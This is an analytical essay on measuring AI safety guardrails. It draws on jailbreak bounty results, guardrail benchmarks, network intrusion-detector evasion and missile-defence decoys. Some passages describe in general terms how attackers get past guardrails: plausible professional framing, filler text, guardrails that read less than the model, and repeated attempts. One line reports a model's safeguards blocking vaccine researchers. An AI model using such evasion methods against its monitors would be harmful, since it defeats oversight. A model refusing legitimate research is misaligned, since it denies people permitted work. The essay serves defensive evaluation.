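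The table's final column gives a 95% interval for each rate, calculated here by assuming that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. For two discoveries, the upper limit is an average count of 7.2, at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 7.2 by 226 gives 0.032 per thousand queries.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand | 95% interval |
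|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The exchange classifier's interval contains the older system's entire interval. If the two systems were equally weak, testers would still find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The final system has the lowest rate, but if it were as weak as the oldest system, testers would still see a result this low about 15% of the time. A campaign would need roughly 2.6 million queries per system to detect a twofold difference reliably.

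Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old one, a result this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs are an improvement, though it doesn't show which is best.

Even that conclusion is uncertain because the campaigns differed. The old classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But for the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave participants sample questions with grading lists. Participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, which may have encouraged them to send more queries for each idea and so lowered the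 rate.

Discoveries are not really independent either. Someone who finds one weakness may soon find a similar one, and thousands of queries can be small variations on a single idea. The true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

The time needed to find an attack is another, rougher measure of difficulty. In the oldest system, participants found four attacks that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The team estimates that the final system was tested for 1,736 hours in total. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight questions answered.

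### Scoring real traffic without blocking it

In a shadow deployment, where verdicts don't affect the answers, an operator can try a new threshold without interrupting anyone. The test also covers the actual mix of subjects and lengths, which assembled test sets only imitate. For a cascade, it shows how much traffic the first stage would escalate, so the operator can plan the second stage's capacity.

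Cunningham and colleagues compare the rate at which their final system flagged traffic in shadow deployment with the other systems' refusal rates during their first weeks of live use. The traffic may have differed between these periods, and only the live systems' users could react to being blocked. Running two guardrails in shadow on the same traffic would give a fairer comparison.

It would also reduce the labelling. Suppose two guardrails each flag 500 requests out of a million, and 400 of those requests are the same. Reviewers would have to label only the 200 requests that just one guardrail flagged to find out which guardrail catches more harmful requests and which raises more false alarms. They still wouldn't learn about harm that both guardrails miss.

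### Public prompts and new ones

Developers can train on published test prompts, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores on those prompts misleading, a problem called contamination. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of it by testing ten open guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Accuracy, the share of prompts classified correctly, was lower on the new prompts for all nine guardrails with published figures. This table shows five of them.

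| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.3 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points |

Part of this fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a guardrail that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. Llama Guard 3's results imply a recall of about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones, so its 26-point fall in accuracy is almost no evidence of how well it generalises. Qwen3Guard, however, caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set, with recall dropping from about 90% to between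 29% and 36%. Sampling error for the new prompts is only about 8 points, too little to explain that drop.

Contamination could explain why they did worse on the new prompts, since public collections of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 were available when developers trained the guardrails. But the new prompts were also harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful, while the new ones put the request in a plausible professional setting. The study's team wrote the new prompts, and Young acknowledges that these may favour styles expected to succeed. A guardrail that was not trained on the public prompts would probably still do worse on the new ones.

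Difficulty alone may not explain why Qwen3Guard fell so much further than Granite Guardian 3.3, which started only 6 points lower. But the two guardrails might also differ in which professional requests they treat as harmful. Young concedes that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, so that familiarity was the main difference.

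Scale AI's *Fortress* has about 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public, and its leaderboard also uses private ones. If the public and private prompts are equally difficult, a much better score on the public ones would suggest contamination. Every adversarial prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't score well on both just by refusing more. However, *Fortress* tests the safeguards of whole models rather than guardrails separately.

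Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, but a small fall in accuracy isn't enough reason to recommend one. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest fall partly because its accuracy started lower. It correctly passed only 66% of harmless prompts, and flagging too readily barely lowers accuracy on a test where nearly every prompt is harmful.

Its results also show how much unreadable answers can matter. Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 50% of harmful prompts, passed 12.5%, and presumably gave no readable verdict on the remaining 37.5%. A system that failed open would stop half of the harmful prompts, while one that failed closed would stop nearly nine in ten. Granite Guardian answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail did so in 14%. Operators should keep such text from reaching the user.

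### Measuring speed as well as accuracy

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, compares specialised guardrails, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models prompted to classify. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public collections. The company plots accuracy against delay and concludes that no guardrail is best for every use. A service that needs an immediate answer, for instance, may find the most accurate one too slow.

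Artificial Analysis did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guardrails in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently, and it published its prompts and settings so others can repeat the test. It also runs a safety index that uses a list of risks NVIDIA and Microsoft developed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

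The main accuracy figure averages F1 scores across the three collections, but F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score about 92% on the collection where 44% of prompts are harmful, and 70% on the one where 7% are. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed.

The instructions given to each model could affect the ranking too. Most of the specialised guardrails used their makers' own format, but a few, including ShieldGemma 9B, received a policy that Artificial Analysis wrote. When Young tried seven sets of instructions, the accuracy of the smaller ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 49% to 69%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only 1 percentage point.

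Artificial Analysis measured delay by sending each model 450 prompts, one at a time. This shows how long a check takes on an idle machine, not how long users wait when the service is busy. NVIDIA publishes timings under load, but for a model that ranks search results. Going from one request at a time to five raised that model's average delay from 85 to 371 milliseconds, while the number of passages processed per second rose by only 15%. The machine was already close to its limit with one request, so the extra requests mostly waited.

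A load test should raise the request rate in steps until the queue starts to grow, using texts as long as those in real traffic. It should report the slowest checks as well as the average, because the slowest are the ones that time out. In a test of 450 requests, an estimate of the slowest 1% is based on only four or five of them.

### Fixed tests and adversaries who adapt

A fixed test usually counts one attempt per prompt, but a real adversary can try again. If a guardrail misses 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but people also learn from each block, which raises it.

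Recall averaged over all input lengths may be a fair estimate for ordinary traffic, but an adversary who knows that filler weakens a guardrail will choose the length at which detection is worst.

Automated red teaming doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Kramár and colleagues first tried repeatedly revising each attack using feedback, but this did not work significantly better than a single rewrite, so the prompts in their final test set don't adapt to the guardrail being tested. They warn that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite recent work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

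Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely only on artificial test sets can fit their guardrails to those tests, and they recommend regular red teaming by people. The results of red teaming still depend on who takes part. Bounty participants found no attack that got past the first cascade and drew answers to all eight questions in the required detail, but outside experts found general ways past it.

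## How network intrusion detectors are overloaded

Security researchers were studying how an adversary could overload a detector decades before companies put guardrails around chatbots. A network intrusion detector watches the traffic between an organisation's computers and the internet and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. It usually works on a copy of the traffic, so it doesn't slow the network down, but new traffic keeps arriving even if the detector hasn't finished with the old.

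### From packets to alarms

Computers split what they send into packets, each with an address and a number that shows where its data belongs in the sequence. The detector copies the packets, puts them in order to rebuild each session (one exchange between two machines), and compares the contents with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Some detectors score how unusual the traffic is instead. Analysts then decide which alarms to investigate. Each of these steps has limited resources and can be overloaded.

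| Step | What can run out | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Copying packets | Buffer space | The detector never examines some packets |
| Rebuilding sessions | Memory | The detector loses track of sessions or crashes |
| Matching or scoring | Processing time | Packets pile up until the buffer overflows |
| Recording | Disk space | Alarms may continue, but the archive has gaps |
| Human review | Attention | Analysts skip alarms or misjudge them |

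Paxson's *Bro*, first published in 1998, describes a detector that monitored the link between Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the internet. On a typical day the laboratory made about 1.2 million connections and transferred 40 GB, an average of under 4 megabits per second on a link that could carry 100. Average load is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector can cope with a burst.

Bro is built much like a cascade. A simple filter discards most packets, an "event engine" turns the rest into events such as "connection established", and scripts written by the laboratory's staff determine the response to each event. When Bro doesn't analyse a connection's contents, it needs only the four or so packets that open and close the connection to record which machines took part, how long the connection lasted, and how much data each machine sent.

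### Overload, crash and subterfuge

Paxson assumed that attackers would know Bro's source code, and sorted their attacks on a detector into overload, crash and subterfuge.

In an overload attack, an attacker sends more traffic than the detector can process and attempts the break-in while it is dropping packets. Because the attacker causes the overload, operators can't count on it rarely coinciding with a break-in. The attacker can't be sure which packets the detector will drop, though, so Paxson recommends keeping the detector's capacity and usual load secret. Bro also counts dropped packets, which lets staff see an overload as it happens.

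A detector can reduce its load by ignoring some kinds of traffic. Web traffic made up 75% to 80% of the laboratory's connections, so ignoring it would free a lot of capacity, but an attacker who knew about the rule could hide a break-in there. A guardrail that skips requests on low-priority subjects under load has the same weakness. Checking a random sample of the skipped requests would at least make hiding among them riskier for the attacker.

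A crash attack stops the detector by triggering a programming error or using up its memory. Bro has a timer that shuts the program down if it gets stuck on one packet. A script then logs the failure and starts a simpler program that records the traffic without analysing it. A crash can prevent a live alarm, but investigators can still find the break-in later, unless it happened in the short gap before recording started. A second machine that records all the time would close that gap.

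This is a useful variation on failing open, because unchecked traffic goes through but can still be checked later. A chatbot operator could do the same with unchecked conversations.

Subterfuge means misleading the detector about what the traffic means. Paxson considered it particularly hard to defend against, partly because a successful attack leaves no trace. A detector that examines each packet separately will miss a telltale phrase split across two packets, and such a split can happen by accident. Rebuilding the session fixes this but takes memory. Bro frees the memory once the receiving machine acknowledges the data. This is safe only if the attacker doesn't control both machines, which Paxson assumed to be the case.

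### Different readings of the same traffic

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, explain that a detector is easy to mislead because it has to predict what the protected machine will do with each packet, and the packet doesn't contain enough information for that. For instance, some operating systems accept damaged packets that others reject, and a machine that is short of memory discards packets it would normally accept.

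An attacker can change only the detector's version of a session by adding data that the detector accepts but the receiving machine rejects. An attacker can also get data past the detector if the detector rejects it but the machine accepts it. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors, and all four were vulnerable to each of their attacks.

A guardrail that reads less text than the model it protects gives attackers a similar opening. This happens when software shortens a prompt for Prompt Guard but not for the model, or when a screening service skips PDFs that the model reads. Disguised requests exploit a similar gap even when the guardrail and the model receive the same text.

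Ptacek and Newsham contrast network detectors with detectors that run on the protected machine and get their information from its operating system. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is a probe, which uses the model's own internal representation of the text. This avoids the risk that a separate classifier might interpret the text differently from the model, but the probe can still misclassify the text.

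### False alarms on demand

An attacker can also exhaust the analysts by making the detector raise so many false alarms that it loses credibility. Paxson added this possibility in a later talk, *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time*, and called it "discredit".

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, tested how easily someone could flood Snort, a widely used open-source detector, with alarms. They wrote a program whose packets could set off nearly all of Snort's signatures, several hundred in total. A separate tool called Stick could imitate 450 attacks in two seconds. At five minutes per alarm, one analyst would need more than 37 hours to investigate those two seconds of traffic.

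The flood of false alarms could hide a real attack, or an attacker could forge addresses to put the blame on somebody else. An attacker could also repeat one kind of harmless activity until analysts filtered out its alarm, then use that activity in a real attack. Patton and colleagues showed that false alarms were easy to produce, but they didn't try any of this on working analysts, so their experiment doesn't show how often a flood would hide a real attack.

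Detectors of the time examined packets separately to save processing, so a single forged packet was enough to trigger an alarm. Patton and colleagues' main proposed fix is to track sessions first. Two machines normally open a connection by exchanging three packets in a fixed order. A detector that records this exchange can ignore a lone packet sent as part of a connection that was never opened.

Patton and colleagues had not tested the repair, and they acknowledge that it is harder to apply to protocols that don't open connections. An attacker who opens a real connection could presumably still cause a false alarm. Tracking connections also uses memory, which an attacker could exhaust to crash the detector.

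### Worst-case processing time

In *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, Smith, Estan and Jha (2006) slowed Snort down with very little traffic. A Snort rule is a list of conditions, such as words that must appear in a certain order. When a condition fails, Snort looks for another place where an earlier one matches, then tries the later ones again. This takes little time on ordinary traffic, but in the worst case the number of checks multiplies. If each of three conditions can match at 100 places, Snort may test a fourth condition a million times (100³).

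About 8% of Snort's more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. Snort normally needed 20.6 seconds per gigabyte, or about 0.03 milliseconds for a full-sized packet, but one packet could take about three seconds with the most vulnerable rule. When Snort joined two packets before checking them, processing was 1.5 million times slower than average.

Smith and colleagues then made 300 break-in attempts over five minutes, amid 10 megabits per second of background traffic, while sending packets designed to slow Snort down.

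| Slowing traffic, kilobits per second | Break-ins detected, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 220 |
| 1.6 | 6 |
| 2.4 | 4 |
| 4.0 | 0 |
| 4.0, with the repair | 300 |

The traffic used to slow Snort was at most 0.04% of the background traffic in the table, so a limit on volume would not have stopped it. The only signs of trouble were heavy processor use and an occasional port-scan warning.

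The repair, called memoization, records what Snort has already tried. If checking a condition from a certain position has led to failure once, it will do so again, so Snort can skip it. In the example above, Snort would test the fourth condition at most 100 times instead of a million. With memoization, attack packets took at most ten times the average processing time, and memory use rose by less than 0.1%. Snort's developers adopted the repair, and Gentoo (2007), a Linux distribution, told its users to upgrade because it knew of no other way to prevent the attack.

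Other researchers had proposed stopping slow checks early or adding machines. Smith and colleagues object that stopping a check leaves a gap in detection, and that extra machines are an expensive defence against this kind of attack. *Robust and Fast Pattern Matching for Intrusion Detection* (2010) argues for a rule language that keeps the computation needed for matching low and predictable. This requirement often conflicts with the need for a language expressive enough to describe attacks precisely.

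A guardrail that reads a text once and produces a score is much less exposed to overload than one that writes out its reasoning, because the computation needed for a single reading depends mainly on the text's length. A token budget limits the reasoning but may change the verdict, whereas the fix to Snort left its verdicts unchanged.

### Grouping alarms and waiting for more

Analysts have limited time, so engineers also try to reduce the number of alarms. Bro recognised more than 70 kinds of odd network behaviour. For each kind, staff could have Bro ignore it, record it in a file, or raise an alarm. They could set the alarm to go off every time, once per connection, or once per source address. Under the per-address setting, a thousand identical events from one machine produced a single alarm. Even with duplicates removed, the file gained several thousand entries on a typical day. Grouping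 by source also does little against a tool like Stick, which used random source addresses.

Another way to reduce work is to wait for more evidence before acting. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and the detector flags half of an intruder's sessions but only 1% of anyone else's. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that the user is an intruder by 50. If alarms are independent, the probability is about 5% after one flagged session, 71% after two in a row and 99% after three. Waiting eases the base-rate problem Axelsson described, but an intruder would need six sessions on average to cause three alarms, and could do a lot of damage in that time.

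Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, mathematically derived the best length of time for an operator to wait before acting. They found the resulting policy difficult to use in many situations, so they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy, which considers only the near future. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best policy and did better than common alternatives, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. The intruders were simulated, so the results don't show how the policy would do against someone who knew about it.

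Delays in blocking attackers can give them time to break in. At Lawrence Berkeley, border routers automatically blocked machines that were scanning the network for weaknesses. According to *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time*, when that blocking failed, a break-in occurred after four hours on average.

Even when a detector raises no false alarms, acting on every sign of trouble isn't always best. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) analyses a simple system with three states, three possible responses and a perfect detector. Depending on how attacks develop and how well responses work, occasional resets can balance cost and risk better than responding partway through an intrusion.

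A chatbot operator can wait for several flags before banning an account, as long as it allows for specialists whose work repeatedly triggers false alarms. Waiting makes less sense for blocking answers, because a single answer about a biological weapon may do harm before there is a second one to check.

### How analysts experience the alarms

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, where analysts monitor networks, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some large organisations received over 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts, which is more than 5,000 alerts per analyst, or more than one every six seconds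 of an eight-hour day.

The paper's title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false but said staff still had to look at them. Further questioning showed that most of these alarms were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", where the detector had correctly found what its rule described but the cause was innocent. For example, Snort kept reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that had a lot of them.

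Making the detector more accurate wouldn't remove these alarms, because the rule is already working as written. An analyst, or a better tool, needs to know about the customer's business to recognize them as harmless. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The vaccine researchers blocked by Fable 5's biology safeguards are in much the same position.

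The interviewees trusted an alarm more when several sources supported it, and less when the tool gave no reason for it. Some worked for contractors that monitor other companies' networks. One of them said analysts there passed on many doubtful alarms to be safe, which moves the work to the customer without reducing it.

Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed $1.6 million system detected the malware, and one security team passed the alarm to another, which took no action. Staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Most centres avoid such automatic responses because they expect false alarms to disrupt the business.

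The study was small, and the researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts, mostly at security companies in Europe. A 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues had concluded instead that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The studies may disagree partly because people differ on whether benign triggers count as false positives.

More recent figures on alarm volume are less reliable. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) cites a survey by Vectra AI, which sells AI tools to security teams. In that survey, 62% of alerts went unread or unanswered for lack of capacity, and 75% of security staff said AI tools had reduced their workload. Only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning, and one interviewee thought these tools raised many false alarms too.

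*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They made the right decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. Whether 83% is good depends on the share of alarms that are false, since if 99% were false, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time. The lack of correct justifications could also make triage harder to automate, because a language model could learn from past decisions which alarms analysts had dismissed, but not reliably why.

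### What carries over to guardrails

Much of this engineering also applies to guardrails. A guardrail's operator can limit the work per item, give the guardrail everything the model reads, and record whatever goes unchecked. Paxson's laboratory also kept its logs indefinitely, and after identifying an attacker, staff searched them for other break-ins that Bro had missed. A chatbot operator could similarly run an improved classifier over stored conversations, as far as its privacy rules allow.

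The repairs that rely on a protocol are much harder to copy in guardrails. Published specifications define how machines open a connection and number their data, so a detector can tell when a packet belongs to no open connection or when a machine has sent two different versions of the same data. No such specification defines harmful language. A worried parent and a poisoner can ask about household cleaners in the same words, and a guardrail has no equivalent of the three-packet exchange to tell them apart. It has to estimate harm from examples or from a written policy, and people disagree about both.

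Network specifications don't always show whether traffic is an attack. Faulty but innocent software also sends conflicting data, so Paxson's check for such data raises false alarms. A signature match shows only that the traffic fits a description, so an analyst still has to decide whether anyone meant harm.

Smith and colleagues cite work by Handley and others on a defence that rewrites traffic into an unambiguous form before it reaches the protected machine, so that the detector and the machine interpret it the same way. The rewriting can, however, alter what the traffic does. An operator could similarly have a model restate each prompt in plain words, then give only that version to both the guardrail and the chatbot. But meaning has no specification, as network protocols do, so the operator would need another fallible model to check that the restated prompt still asked for the same thing.

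## How missile defences tell warheads from decoys

A long-range missile can release decoys along with its warhead, so defenders have to work out which object to destroy. In space, a heavy warhead and a light balloon follow the same path, so defenders can't tell them apart by motion alone, even though they can predict that motion far more exactly than anyone can define harmful language.

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study for the American Physical Society (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2022; revised 2025), divides the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) into three phases. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Midcourse gives the defence the most time, so Ground-based Midcourse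 Defense (GMD), the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs, tries to destroy warheads in space.

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, explains how they work. Sensors detect a launch and send their data to a control system, which fires one or more interceptors. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle", which uses its own sensors to steer into the warhead, destroying it on impact.

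### Why light and heavy objects fly together

Gravity accelerates every object equally, whatever its mass. Air resistance, or drag, does not:

deceleration from drag = ρ × v² × C × A / (2 × m)

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C a number that depends on its shape, A its frontal area and m its mass. If a half-kilogram balloon and a 1,000-kilogram warhead have the same size and shape and move through the same air at the same speed, drag slows the balloon 2,000 times as strongly. In space ρ is practically zero, so drag is negligible and the difference in mass no longer matters. If the missile releases both objects at nearly the same speed and in the same direction, they stay close together for thousands of kilometres.

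*MDA Discrimination* (2010) is the public summary of a classified study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government. It defines discrimination as distinguishing warheads from the harmless objects around them. It points out that a defence needs discrimination even if the attacker adds no decoys, because fuel tanks and booster stages travel with the warhead.

The atmosphere eventually separates light decoys from heavier warheads but, according to Lamb and colleagues, only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A defence that relies on this has to launch its interceptors from close to the target, so it can protect only a limited area, such as a city or a military base.

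### What the sensors can compare

A radar measures an object's distance by the time its echo takes to return, and its speed towards or away from the radar by the shift in the echo's frequency. The strength of the echo depends on the object's size, shape, material and orientation, so changes in strength can reveal that the object is spinning or tumbling. Shorter waves generally show finer detail. X-band radars use waves about 3 centimetres long, and S-band radars about 10 centimetres.

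GMD has one large X-band radar for discrimination, on a floating platform. Its field of view is too narrow to observe several missiles properly at once. The newer Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can observe several, but it shows less detail because it works in the S-band.

The kill vehicle carries infrared sensors, which measure the heat an object gives off. That heat depends on the object's temperature, surface and size. Lamb and colleagues report that the vehicle first detects the objects as points of light about one minute before impact, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

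Measuring a difference between objects is useful only if the defenders know what it indicates. In 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board noted that an earlier planned system relied on "hoped-for detectable differences" in the objects' emissions, shapes and motions. GMD's kill vehicle compares its readings with stored information about how the warhead should look, much as Snort compares network traffic with descriptions of known attacks.

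An attacker can defeat this comparison by building decoys that look like warheads, or by making the warhead look like a decoy, for example by putting it inside a balloon and releasing empty balloons alongside it. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* calls the first method imitation and the second antisimulation.

Better sensors make imitation harder, because decoys have to match the warhead in every property the defence can measure. Stored knowledge of what a bare warhead looks like is much less useful against antisimulation, such as hiding the warhead in one of many balloons. The defence then has to look for indirect signs of a heavy object inside a balloon, such as its effect on the balloon's temperature or movement. The attacker can also make every balloon slightly different, so that the one with the warhead doesn't stand out.

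### How hard decoys are to build

Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) argued in *Countermeasures*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also defeat the planned American defence. These physicists and engineers worked from public information. They assumed the defence would have every sensor and interceptor planned for 2010 or later, and still concluded that it would fail against warheads hidden among balloons.

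JASON's scientists, who had access to classified information, reached a more qualified conclusion. They wrote that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defence couldn't handle at a reasonable marginal cost. Relative cost therefore matters as well as physics. If another balloon is cheap and another interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, the attacker can keep adding balloons for longer than the defence can keep adding interceptors. But JASON also said that much remained to be learned about how feasible and effective countermeasures would be in practice.

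CSIS uses the history of weapons programmes to argue that critics underestimate how hard it is to develop countermeasures. By 1978 the United States had spent $9.4 billion (in 2024 dollars) on a programme to develop decoys, re-entry vehicles and other ways to get past missile defences. Formal work on countermeasures began in 1958, but by 1967 only one American missile force had equipment dedicated to them. An early device for dispensing chaff, reflective material meant to hide a warhead from radar, didn't fully conceal the warhead. The Air Force's technical community came to prefer putting several real warheads on each missile.

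The Soviet Union also had trouble making countermeasures work. In a 1961 test of an experimental defence, operators could tell inflatable decoys from the real target, a second countermeasure failed to open, and a change in radar pulses defeated a third. This account comes from the defence's chief designer, who had an interest in its success. Soviet officials later rated all three countermeasure projects highly.

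These histories are good evidence that a first attempt at decoys may fail, but they don't show that a smaller country couldn't succeed today. The American programme covered much more than light decoys for use in space, and it had to prepare for a rival superpower's defences. CSIS also notes that American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. However, the Patriot system used there works inside the atmosphere, where light decoys lose their advantage, so its successes are little evidence of how well a defence can tell warheads from decoys in space.

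Lamb and colleagues mainly consider North Korea. They report that American intelligence agencies think it has probably developed countermeasures, though it hasn't demonstrated them on a long-range missile. An attacker might need flight tests to trust imitation decoys, but it could use ground tests, which nobody would see, for balloons that enclose a warhead. A lack of observed tests is therefore weak evidence that a country has no such balloons.

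CSIS complains that writers on countermeasures overwhelmingly cite one assessment from 25 years ago. Lamb and colleagues do cite Sessler and colleagues for the claim that balloons can mimic a warhead effectively, and the physicist Steve Fetter worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. JASON's work separately supports the view that telling warheads from decoys is very difficult, but not the claim that every missile state can defeat the defence.

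### What GMD has demonstrated

*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon test office DOT&E, says GMD has shown that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures when it has its full set of sensors. The public assessment doesn't define "small number" or "simple".

Lamb and colleagues quote nearly identical wording from the year before. They accept that the system may have some capability against the simplest attacks, but think it would probably not be very effective in battle. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a country that could build an ICBM would use only simple countermeasures with it.

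The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, argues that newer sensors are improving discrimination. On 23 June 2025, it tested the Alaskan radar with a target that imitated an ICBM and flew more than 2,000 kilometres over the northern Pacific. This was the radar's first flight test with a live target of that kind, according to the agency's announcement, *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* (Hair, 2025). The radar found and tracked the target and reported its position, and GMD used the data for a simulated engagement.

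The test shows that the radar can track such a target and pass on the data. No interceptor flew, and the agency didn't publish how often the radar could tell a warhead from a decoy. Collins (2026), the general who directs the agency, told Congress that the same test was also a "huge success" for new object-classification software on an older radar, but gave no error rates.

Collins expects further improvements. The agency plans to launch two prototype satellites in 2029 that will follow missiles throughout their flight and distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones. The Next Generation Interceptor, due in 2030, will carry several kill vehicles instead of one. The extra kill vehicles let the defence attack more of the objects it can't identify, though they don't improve discrimination, as Lamb and colleagues note.

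### How realistic the tests are

GMD interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the study's 2025 revision. With only 20 tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, even if the tests were representative of real attacks.

Critics object that the tests were much easier than an attack would be. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019) reports that none of the 18 tests up to 2018 included realistic decoys. According to Lamb and colleagues, the decoys were deliberately much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance to use that difference. In every successful test, the agency also chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.

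In a related white paper, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) argues that the defence is unlikely to have this advance information in a real attack, because the attacker controls how the warhead and decoys look. The tests therefore measured whether GMD could use a known difference to find the target. Such tests can reveal faults in the machinery, but a good score doesn't show that the system can recognise anything new. The same is true of a guardrail tested on its own training data.

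The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, raises similar concerns. It reports that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have covered too narrow a range of countermeasures and of numbers of missiles attacking together. The Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to imitate combat. It also stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole system in fiscal year 2024, and DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

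The agency has practical reasons to choose easy tests that it expects to pass. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency hopes that successes will discourage other countries from investing in missiles, whereas a public failure could encourage them. Collins says the agency now plans to offer opportunities for testing at least once a quarter. More tests would help to measure reliability, but they would measure discrimination only if the targets became harder to identify.

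One way to make tests harder is to have other people design the decoys. The Missile Defense Agency once sponsored a "Red Team" of outside scientists, with no inside knowledge of its technology, to challenge its assumptions about countermeasures. The agency later gave them that knowledge and renamed them the "Black Team". Their recommendations led it to change its whole approach to telling warheads from decoys in 2006, although existing equipment and contracts slowed the change. JASON recommended going further and creating an independent body to design countermeasures and, where justified, build and fly them in intercept tests.

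### How many interceptors decoys use up

A simple model shows how discrimination errors affect both the number of interceptors the defence needs and its chance of success. An attack contains W warheads and D decoys. The defence identifies each real warhead as a warhead with probability p_w, and mistakes each decoy for one with probability p_d. It fires n interceptors at every object that it takes for a warhead, and each interceptor destroys its target with probability k. On average, the defence needs:

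interceptors = n × (p_w × W + p_d × D)

A warhead gets through if the defence fails to recognise it or if all n interceptors miss:

chance that a warhead gets through = 1 − p_w × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

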